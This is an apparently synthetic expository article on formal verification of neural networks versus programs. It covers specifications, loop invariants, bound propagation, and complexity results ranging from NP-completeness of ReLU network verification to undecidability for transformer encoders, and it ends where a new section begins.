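# Neural networks versus programs as targets of formal verification

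## What does a verifier check in a program, and what in a network?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property on every allowed input. Testing checks only some of those inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved, instruction by instruction, that a routine for computing factorials was correct. Floyd, Hoare and Naur turned such arguments into systematic program logics in the late 1960s. Today aircraft makers apply the resulting tools to flight software, and Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how the certification standard DO-178C came to accept formal proof alongside tests and reviews.

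Neural networks arrived in this field much later. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions, although a machine wrote them. Albarghouthi counts networks as programs and expects decades of work on program verification to carry over to them. Some of it does, and how much depends on how programs and networks are built. The differences are easiest to see by asking the same question about one small example of each.

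### The question in both cases

A verifier needs a system and a property written in logic. The property, or specification, has two halves. A precondition P picks out the inputs that matter, and a postcondition Q states what must be true of the outputs. If f is the function that the system computes, the claim to prove is:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for networks in exactly this form. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes software verification as a very similar problem, in which the tool either proves the property for all inputs or returns values that lead to a violation.

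Tools often try to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. If a tool can show that none exists, it has proved the property. The annual competition for network verifiers uses this method. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each specification file describes what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

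A sound verifier never reports "proved" for a property that fails. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, and a complete tool may take too long to be practical. Definitions of "complete" vary a little. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) requires only that the tool prove every property that holds, which a tool could do by always answering "proved".

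Most designers put soundness first and accept that their tool will sometimes fail to reach an answer. It may then raise a false alarm, a warning about a system that is correct. At VNN-COMP, an incorrect answer loses 150 points, while a timeout or an "unknown" earns none and a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10.

### A program with a loop and a branch

The following program divides one whole number by another and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. It adds a final rounding step to a division example from the Pennsylvania lecture.

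```
requires  a ≥ 0 and b > 0
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    q := q + 1
    r := r − b
if 2·r ≥ b:
    q := q + 1
ensures   |a − q·b| ≤ b/2
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. With a = 7 and b = 3, the loop runs twice and leaves q = 2 and r = 1. The test in the branch fails, so q stays at 2, and 2·3 = 6 is within 1.5 of 7. If the programmer had typed r > 0 in the branch instead of 2·r ≥ b, q would end at 3. Then a = 7, b = 3 would be a counterexample, because 3·3 = 9 is 2 away from 7, which is more than 1.5.

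A verifier can deal with the branch by looking at two cases. The loop is harder, because the number of passes depends on the inputs. Two passes suffice for 7 and 3, while 7 million and 3 require more than two million, and no finite list of cases covers every a and b. The standard remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here a suitable invariant is "a = q·b + r, and r ≥ 0". Three short checks then take the place of an endless list:

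1. The invariant is true at the start. There q = 0 and r = a, so the equation reads a = 0·b + a, and the precondition supplies a ≥ 0.
2. One pass preserves it. The new values give (q + 1)·b + (r − b), which again equals a, and because the pass only happens when r ≥ b, the new r is not negative.
3. The invariant implies the postcondition once the loop has ended. At that point 0 ≤ r < b. If 2·r ≥ b, the branch raises q, and q·b overshoots a by b − r, which is at most b/2. Otherwise q·b falls short of a by r, which is less than b/2.

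An invariant must be true and also strong enough to complete the proof. The lecture's version omits r ≥ 0, so the third check fails. The values a = 4, b = 3, q = 2, r = −2 satisfy the equation and the condition for leaving the loop, but bq is 6, which is 2 away from 4. The program never reaches that state, although the weaker invariant allows it.

The verifier hands checks like these to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints that mix arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not". It gives the solver the negation of each check, so the check holds if the solver finds that no solution exists, and any solution it finds shows where the check fails. In deductive verification, the tradition that runs from Floyd and Hoare to present-day tools, the user normally has to supply the invariants, and Urban and Miné consider the need for such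 annotations the main limit on automation.

Abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, lets a tool compute an invariant automatically. The tool runs the program on sets of values and encloses each set in a simple shape. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain, and the simplest domain consists of intervals.

With b fixed at 3 in the program above, q lies in [0, 0] when the analysis first reaches the loop. The interval must grow to [0, 1] after one pass, [0, 2] after two, and so on without end. An operation called widening stops this growth by jumping to [0, ∞), which is correct but coarse. For r, the analysis finds r ≥ 0 inside the loop and 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 after it. These facts are sound but do not prove the rounding property, because an interval describes one variable at a time and cannot express a = 3q + r. A relational domain also records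 constraints between variables. One such domain is polyhedra, which are sets of linear inequalities. Polyhedra can preserve that equation through the loop, but they require more computation.

### A network as a list of assignments

A feedforward network has no while loops. Bollig defines it as a sequence of layers, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector f(Wx + c), where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector c holds the biases, and f is the activation function. The first step, Wx + c, is an affine map, which multiplies the inputs by constants, adds them up and adds another constant. Each entry of the result is a pre-activation, usually written z. In most networks, the activation function then acts on each entry separately. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with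 zero. A neuron is one entry of a layer, and neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

The network written out as code is a straight-line program, a list of assignments that each run exactly once. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives networks to its analyser in this form. The order of the list is partly arbitrary, since two neurons in the same layer do not need each other's results. Albarghouthi therefore describes a network as a data-flow graph, which records what each operation needs, whereas a program's control-flow graph records which instruction runs next. Recurrent networks, which read sequences such as sentences, do contain a loop, but its number of passes equals the length of the input, so a verifier can find that number in advance and write the loop out as a longer loop-free network. By contrast, finding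 the number of passes in the division program amounts to doing the division.

A network's assignments are long compared with a program statement such as r := r − b, which reads two variables. In a fully connected layer, every neuron reads every output of the previous layer. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a first layer of 100 neurons has 78,400 weights, and each of its 100 assignments has 784 products on the right-hand side.

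An optimisation procedure, rather than a person, adjusted those weights until the outputs fitted a set of examples. Bollig illustrates the result with two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first has the weights 1, −1 and 0, and computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The last two terms add up to x2, so a reader can quickly confirm that the output is the larger of x1 and x2. The second network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9. Those outputs suggest that it approximates the maximum, which would be hard to guess from the weights.

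The origin of the weights also affects what people can use a verifier to prove. The division program's postcondition specifies what the program is meant to do. An equivalent postcondition for an image classifier would have to define "cat" in logic, and Albarghouthi observes that people train networks for such tasks because they lack such a definition. People therefore verify narrower properties of networks.

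The best-studied property of a network is local robustness, which requires that a classifier's answer stay the same for all inputs within a given distance of one chosen input. For a greyscale image with brightness values between 0 and 1, the precondition might be that no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, and the postcondition that the classifier outputs the original label.

Other properties come from engineers who know the application. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft, often used as a test case, scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. One of the network's properties, reproduced by Albarghouthi, is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Such properties refer only to inputs and outputs.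 VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, had no way to refer to a hidden neuron when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed it in 2025.

### A two-neuron example

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to show a network verifier at work. The example below is the first part of one that Singh and colleagues use:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], and the postcondition is that y is at most 2.5. The property holds because y never exceeds 2, but a verifier has to prove it for infinitely many inputs.

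A verifier can give the whole problem to an SMT solver. The constraints are the ranges of x1 and x2, the two sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the two ReLUs, the equation y = h1 + h2, and the negated postcondition y > 2.5. Each ReLU becomes the constraint that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the constraints, it has proved the property. The translation needs no invariant because the network has no loop.

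Bound propagation takes less computation and can be tried first. The verifier works through the layers, computing lower and upper bounds for every neuron that hold for all allowed inputs. If the bounds on the output are tight enough to establish the property, the proof is finished. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that sound verifiers without a guarantee of completeness often use this method together with linear approximation of the activation functions.

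**Interval bounds.** The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron, as in the interval analysis of the division program. Since x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the interval [0, 2] for both h1 and h2. Adding these intervals gives y in [0, 4], so the method proves y ≤ 4 but neither proves nor disproves y ≤ 2.5.

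The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x2. The value h1 = 2 occurs only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and h2 = 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so no input produces both. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

**A linear upper bound.** A better method keeps the dependence on the inputs for as long as it can. The affine maps pose no difficulty, since a sum of linear expressions is linear. The ReLUs do. Suppose a pre-activation z ranges over [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0, so in both cases it is linear over the whole range. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: its bounds leave open which of the two pieces applies. The verifier then replaces the ReLU by straight lines that enclose it, a step that goes by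 the name of linear relaxation. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

Singh and colleagues prove the inequality in two cases. For negative z, the left side is 0, and the right side is not negative because z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, the claim is z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying by u − l and cancelling zu on both sides leaves −zl ≤ −ul, which is equivalent to z ≤ u because −l is positive.

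In the example both neurons are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2. The upper line is 2(z + 2)/4, or z/2 + 1. Therefore:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

y = h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This time x2 cancels, because the verifier put in numbers only at the end. The bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The remaining slack comes from the relaxation. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for instance, both pre-activations equal 1 and both ReLUs return 1, but the upper line for each is at 1.5.

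Both bounds are correct, but neither method proves or refutes the property, so a sound tool with only these methods would return "unknown". The relaxed bound reaches 3 wherever x1 = 1, but the real network outputs y = 2 at all of those inputs. Such a point is a spurious counterexample, which violates the property in the simplified model but not in the network.

To get a definite answer, a tool can then use branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, for example z1 ≥ 0 and z1 < 0, computes new bounds for each, and splits again only the cases that the bounds leave undecided. α,β-CROWN, which took first place at VNN-COMP 2026, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

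### The contrasts side by side

The calculation above treats x1, x2 and the weights as exact real numbers, as most network verifiers do, but Manino and colleagues stress that a software verifier must follow the machine's finite-precision arithmetic. The division program and the two-neuron network illustrate the following differences.

| | Program | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Common, with a number of passes that may depend on the input | None; each assignment runs once |
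| Branching | Explicit tests decide which statements run | Every neuron runs; each ReLU has two linear pieces |
| Width and density | A statement usually reads a few variables | A neuron in a fully connected layer reads the whole previous layer |
| Origin of the constants | A programmer chose them | Training set them |
| Meaning of intermediate values | Named variables with an intended role | Hidden neurons without an agreed role |
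| Arithmetic | Machine integers and floating-point numbers | Real numbers, in most verifiers |

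## How hard is it to decide the question in each case?

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every instance in finitely many steps. No algorithm decides, for all programs, whether a program satisfies its specification. Such an algorithm does exist for feedforward ReLU networks with linear specifications, although every known one can take an impractically long time. Much of this contrast comes from loops and unlimited memory, so it shrinks when the program lacks one of them.

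### Loops and unlimited memory

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If a procedure halts(p, i) always answered correctly for a program p and an input i, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of a program p and calls halts(p, p). If the answer is "stops", D enters an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. D therefore stops on its own text exactly if halts(D, D) returns "runs forever". So the procedure is wrong about D, and no such procedure can exist.

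A verifier that was sound and complete for all programs would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To find out whether a program p stops on input i, one could write a program that runs p on i and have the verifier check it against the postcondition "false". A postcondition of the kind used for the division program applies only to runs that finish, so this one holds exactly when p never stops on i. Even short programs can be hard to verify. A few lines of code can search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding it. Proving the postcondition "false" for that program would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

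Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose the property is "returns 0 on every input". Given a program p and an input i, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on i and then returns 0. The new program has the property exactly when p stops on i, so a decision procedure for the property would again solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide.

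The proofs need programs that can run for unlimited steps and use unlimited memory. Suppose the division program stores a, b, q and r as 32-bit integers. Its variables then have 2^128 possible combinations of values, and execution can be at only a few positions in the program. A run with more steps than there are combinations of values and positions must repeat one of them, and from then on it loops forever. A verifier could therefore simulate the program on every input and stop each simulation at that limit. This is hopeless in practice, since 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38, but it shows that the question is decidable for a program with loops and finite memory. In general, when the variables occupy n bits, deciding whether such a program can reach a bad state is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem.

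Manino and colleagues tested software verifiers on neural network code. They note that software verification is undecidable in general, and they made sure it was decidable for each of their test programs.

### Guess the phases, then solve a linear program

A feedforward network has no loops, so running it always takes the same number of steps. If its inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible inputs, so a verifier cannot try them all. It can instead search over the combinations of ReLU phases, which are finite in number.

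Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, state the problem as a search for a counterexample. Given a network with ReLU or identity activations, one set of linear inequalities describing the allowed inputs and another describing the forbidden outputs, they ask whether any allowed real-valued input produces a forbidden output.

This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" instance has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. Here the certificate is the activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are on. As in the SMT translation of the two-neuron network, each ReLU stands for a choice between two pairs of linear constraints (z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0), and the pattern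 determines that choice. The other constraints are already linear, so the result is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities over real variables. Algorithms known since the late 1970s can solve linear programs in polynomial time. If the system has a solution, its input values are a counterexample. Conversely, any counterexample produces an activation pattern whose linear program has a solution.

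The two-neuron network from the previous section has four activation patterns. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The property to prove was y ≤ 2.5.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y in this case | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 2.5, so the four linear programs together prove the property, which interval bounds and a single linear relaxation could not prove. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the pattern "on, on" would be a certificate that it fails, and the linear program for that pattern would return an input such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

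A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns. Because the search for a counterexample is in NP, a correct guess can be checked quickly, but it may still take a tool a long time to find. A single pattern that contains a counterexample refutes the property, so a proof has to rule out every pattern. Proving the property is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" instances have short certificates. The next section explains how solvers avoid going through all the patterns.

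The counterexample itself can also serve as the certificate, provided that one with a short description exists. In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that a real number can have arbitrarily many digits, and that the paper gave no reason why a counterexample with a short description should exist. Katz and colleagues later published an extended version with the same gap. The linear program closes it, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange derive the missing bound this way and extend membership in NP to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces.

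The question remains decidable for much richer specifications. Bollig translates a ReLU network in polynomial time into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic with linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, so it can decide whether every possible output vector arises from some input. This question has the form "for all y there exists x" and goes beyond a search for one counterexample.

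### A fair comparison

The argument about activation patterns also applies to programs. A ReLU is equivalent to the program statement "if z < 0 then h := 0 else h := z". For any loop-free program over real variables whose assignments and tests are all linear, guessing the outcome of each test leaves a linear programming problem, so verification is in NP, as it is for ReLU networks. If the variables are integers, guessing leaves an integer linear programming problem, which is itself NP-complete, but verification as a whole is still in NP.

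The restriction to linear arithmetic is essential. If a loop-free program can multiply integer variables of unlimited size, it can evaluate any polynomial and test whether the result is zero. Deciding whether any input makes the result zero is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970. This problem does not arise for a ReLU network because it multiplies its inputs only by constants.

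Sälzer and Lange describe the remaining difference in terms of length and width. For a program that moves between discrete states, the difficulty is how long the route to the bad state may be. In a network, the number of layers fixes the length of the route, and the difficulty is the width of the continuous space of possible values.

### A logical formula inside a network

The activation-pattern argument gives an upper limit on the difficulty. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is called NP-complete. Their proof translates formulas from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by AND, where each clause joins up to three true-or-false variables or their negations by OR. The question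 is whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Manino and colleagues use the following building blocks:

- NOT x is 1 − x.
- The OR of x1, …, xn is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − … − xn). If every variable is 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If at least one variable is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1.
- The AND of x1, …, xn is ReLU(1 − n + x1 + … + xn), which is 1 if all n variables are 1 and 0 otherwise.

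These formulas work only if the inputs really are 0 or 1, and a precondition made of linear inequalities can't ensure that. It can confine x to the interval [0, 1], but this also admits 0.5. The encoding therefore adds the condition

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, for x in [0, 1].

If x ≤ 1/2, the ReLU returns 0 and the condition becomes x = 0. If x > 1/2, the ReLU returns 2x − 1, the left side becomes 1 − x, and the condition holds only at x = 1.

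A formula with two variables shows how the pieces fit together:

(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

No assignment satisfies the formula, because each of the four assignments violates exactly one clause. The network has one ReLU per clause, and that ReLU returns 1 if the assignment violates the clause. For example, the pre-activation for the clause "a OR NOT b" is 1 − a − (1 − b), which simplifies to b − a.

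```
v1 = ReLU(1 − a − b)      for  a OR b
v2 = ReLU(b − a)          for  a OR NOT b
v3 = ReLU(a − b)          for  NOT a OR b
v4 = ReLU(a + b − 1)      for  NOT a OR NOT b
y1 = 1 − v1 − v2 − v3 − v4
y2 = a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1)
```

The verifier must decide whether some a and b in [0, 1] give y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. Requiring y1 = 1 ensures that no clause is violated, so the AND does not need its outer ReLU. The sum y2 has one part for each variable, and neither part can be negative, so y2 = 0 forces both variables to be 0 or 1.

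| a | b | Violated clause | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a OR b | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a OR NOT b | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | NOT a OR b | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | NOT a OR NOT b | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1 | 1 |

Without y2, the inputs a = b = 1/2 in the last row would count as a solution of an unsatisfiable formula. Dropping the clause "a OR b", along with v1, makes the formula satisfiable, and the network then returns y1 = 1 and y2 = 0 at a = b = 0.

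Formulas with two variables per clause are easy to decide, so this example is not a hard instance. The same construction works with three variables per clause, and the network grows only in proportion to the formula. A polynomial-time verifier for ReLU networks would therefore decide 3SAT in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Manino and colleagues used the construction to build 96 "SAT ReLU" networks for NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their collection of neural network code for testing software verifiers. Half of the networks encode satisfiable formulas. The formulas have between 5 and 144 variables and from one to six times as many clauses, so the largest network has 864 ReLUs for clauses and 288 for the binary condition. The correct answers are known in advance because of how the formulas are generated. To make a satisfiable formula, the generator picks an assignment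 and adds random clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, it starts from "x1 AND NOT x1" and repeatedly replaces a clause c with the pair "c OR x" and "c OR NOT x", which together are equivalent to c. Two replacements turn "a AND NOT a" into the four-clause formula above.

### The error in the original proof

The 2017 proof used a different condition to force the inputs to be binary. For a small constant ε, it required

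ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

and claimed that within [0, 1] only values within ε of 0 or 1 satisfy this. Sälzer and Lange tried x = 2ε. Both ReLUs return 0 there, so the condition holds although x is not within ε of either end. In fact every x in [0, 1] satisfies it when ε is at most 1/2. The condition excludes nothing, and fractional inputs like those in the last row of the table get through.

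Katz and colleagues corrected this error in their extended version. Sälzer and Lange repaired it independently with the condition ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2, which holds exactly when x is 0 or 1. The condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 is Manino and colleagues' own repair. Sälzer and Lange see no reason to doubt the theorem. With both halves of the proof repaired, finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete.

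### How little is needed for hardness

Sälzer and Lange show that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and with a specification that only limits individual variables. Their network adds up |x − 1/2| for each of the n variables and subtracts 1 for each violated clause. With every input in [0, 1], each variable contributes at most 1/2, and it contributes 1/2 only at 0 or 1. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs are binary and violate no clause.

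The problem also remains NP-hard when the weights are restricted. This is true of networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d, and of ReLU networks in which every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. The NP-hardness therefore does not depend on dense layers, although they cause other difficulties for verifiers.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below a threshold t for every input in a set S. This holds for every choice of t and every S that contains some ball, however small, so the input region is not the source of the hardness.

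Froese and colleagues start their proof from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether one can split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input x_i per node i and computes the sum of w_ij·|x_i − x_j| over all edges, where w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. Setting x_i to 1 in one group and 0 in the other makes the output equal to the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive for some input exactly when a split with positive total weight exists.

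This network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable biases then moves the origin into S and the output value 0 to t. In the worst case, deciding a local robustness property with a tiny radius can therefore be as hard as deciding a property of the whole input space.

### Fixing the number of ReLUs or inputs

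The hardness proofs rely on networks whose number of ReLUs grows with the size of the formula. If the number of ReLUs is instead capped at a fixed k, a verifier solves at most 2^k linear programs, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. This is useful only when k is small, since 20 ReLUs give up to about a million linear programs and 100 give up to about 10^30.

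Limiting the number of inputs makes the question easier to decide because it limits how many activation patterns can occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches phase where its pre-activation is zero. With two inputs, this happens along a line in the plane, and the lines for 100 neurons divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. The activation pattern is constant inside each region, so inputs off the lines produce at most 5,051 of the 2^100 conceivable patterns. With d inputs and m ReLUs in one hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like m^d.

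Froese and colleagues apply this to the question of whether a bias-free network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLUs and one output is ever positive. The regions are then cones that meet at the origin, and the network is linear on each, so it is enough to test the rays along the edges of the cones. There are at most 2·m^(d−1) or 2^(m+1) of these rays, whichever is smaller. With two inputs and 100 ReLUs, there are at most 200. For each fixed d, the running time is polynomial in m, but the exponent grows with d. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and with 100 ReLUs the first bound is 2·100^783, far larger than the second, 2^101, so limiting the number of inputs doesn't help for images.

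Complexity theorists distinguish this from fixed-parameter tractability, in which the exponential part of the running time depends only on the parameter and multiplies a polynomial with a fixed exponent. The task is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs. Froese and colleagues proved that a different problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs, is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. Their algorithm searches for a region where the property fails by choosing ReLUs to switch on. It considers at most d + 1 candidates at each step and makes at most d choices in a row, so its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

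### Sigmoid and tanh

All these results depend on activation functions with linear pieces. The sigmoid function, e^z/(e^z + 1), and the related tanh are smooth curves, and fixing a phase does not make them linear. Whether verification is decidable for networks that use them is tied to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers, and he asked whether such an algorithm still exists when the exponential function is added. That problem is still open.

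Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect the two questions. If Tarski's extended theory is decidable, then so is the verification of sigmoid and tanh networks, because a verifier can replace each equation y = sigmoid(x) by (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. The reverse direction is harder, and their proof needs networks that can also use a less common activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the inverse functions of sigmoid and tanh then combine into a logarithm:

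sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

A specification can use logarithms to express multiplication, since ln(a·b) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and the proof then recovers the exponential function. The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, with exact real arithmetic and rational weights. For networks limited to sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues prove only that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable.

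Decidability remains open for these networks because nobody has found a general algorithm or proved that none exists. Isac and colleagues also report two earlier partial results. Verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer. And if the verifier may be wrong by a small margin ε, the problem becomes NP-complete for any activation function whose rate of change has a fixed limit, which covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. In that version, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks whether the output can reach −ε instead of 0. The undecided cases are therefore those in which the output comes extremely close to the threshold.

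### Quantized networks and graph networks

A quantized network stores its weights and intermediate values in a fixed number of bits, often eight. It has finitely many inputs, so the verification problem is decidable, but Isac and colleagues report that it is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications, which state conditions on binary numbers of a given width. PSPACE contains NP, because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be strictly larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

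The PSPACE-hardness result concerns what happens as the bit width grows, so it doesn't imply that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. A counterexample for an 8-bit network is a short string of bits, and running the network checks it. For specifications without quantifiers, this places the problem in NP, provided that the values are no longer than the description of the problem. But bit-vector logic often writes the width as a binary number. The width 1,000,000 takes 20 binary digits to write, while a value of that width has a million bits. A counterexample can then be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and the argument for NP fails. A later section covers whether a proof about real numbers carries over to finite-precision arithmetic.

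A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule or a road map, as input and updates the values at each node using those of its neighbours. Isac and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for some of these models. For one fixed graph, a graph network with ReLUs and weighted sums can be rewritten as an ordinary feedforward network, so undecidability in such a model can only come from properties that cover graphs of unlimited size.

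### Transformer encoders

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also accept inputs of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the encoder, which reads a whole sequence of symbols, called a word, at once. Each layer updates every position using attention, a weighted sum of values from the other positions. The question is whether a given encoder accepts at least one word, meaning that it outputs 1 for that word. This is a simple form of the search for a counterexample, so any hardness result for it also applies to richer properties.

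The difficulty depends on the arithmetic and the word length. NEXPTIME, which appears in the table below, is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and checking times.

| Assumptions | Is there an accepted word? |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, words of any length | Undecidable |
| On the order of log n bits of precision for a word of length n | Undecidable |
| Words of at most n symbols, with n written in unary (n strokes) | NP-complete |
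| Words of at most n symbols, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic and position codes that repeat periodically | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic and any position codes | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

The undecidability proofs require an encoder in which each symbol carries its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, a small ReLU network helps compute the attention scores, and each position attends only to those with the highest score. Such an encoder can check whether a word describes a correct tiling of an unbounded region, and whether a correct tiling exists is known to be undecidable. The encoder can still do this check with only about log n bits of precision for a word of length n, because the precision grows with the word.

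Once the words have a maximum length, a verifier can in principle try them all. The two completeness results assume that the class of encoders includes the kind just described and that running an encoder takes polynomial time. The results differ because of how the maximum length is written, as with bit widths. In binary, 20 digits are enough to allow words of a million symbols.

Fixed-width arithmetic limits the encoder in a similar way. With b bits there are only 2^b numbers, so the position codes eventually repeat and the encoder can no longer tell all positions apart. This makes the question decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard problems are provably outside NP, whereas PSPACE-hard problems are only conjectured to be. The NEXPTIME upper bound in the table covers encoders with periodic position codes that use either softmax (the usual smooth weighting of attention scores) or the highest-score rule.

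Undecidability rules out only tools that are at once fully automatic, sound and complete. The verification methods for transformers that Sälzer and colleagues surveyed were all incomplete, so the theorem does not affect them directly. Recurrent networks and models that generate text token by token reintroduce loops, because each step feeds its result into the next and the number of steps may have no limit.

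## Is a ReLU activation pattern the same thing as a program path?

Writing each ReLU as an if-statement turns a network into a branching program. An activation pattern records which branch each if-statement took, as a path does in any loop-free program. In theory the match is exact, and several program-analysis tools rely on it to analyse networks. How well they work depends on how many patterns occur and what separates one pattern from another.

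### Symbolic execution of a program

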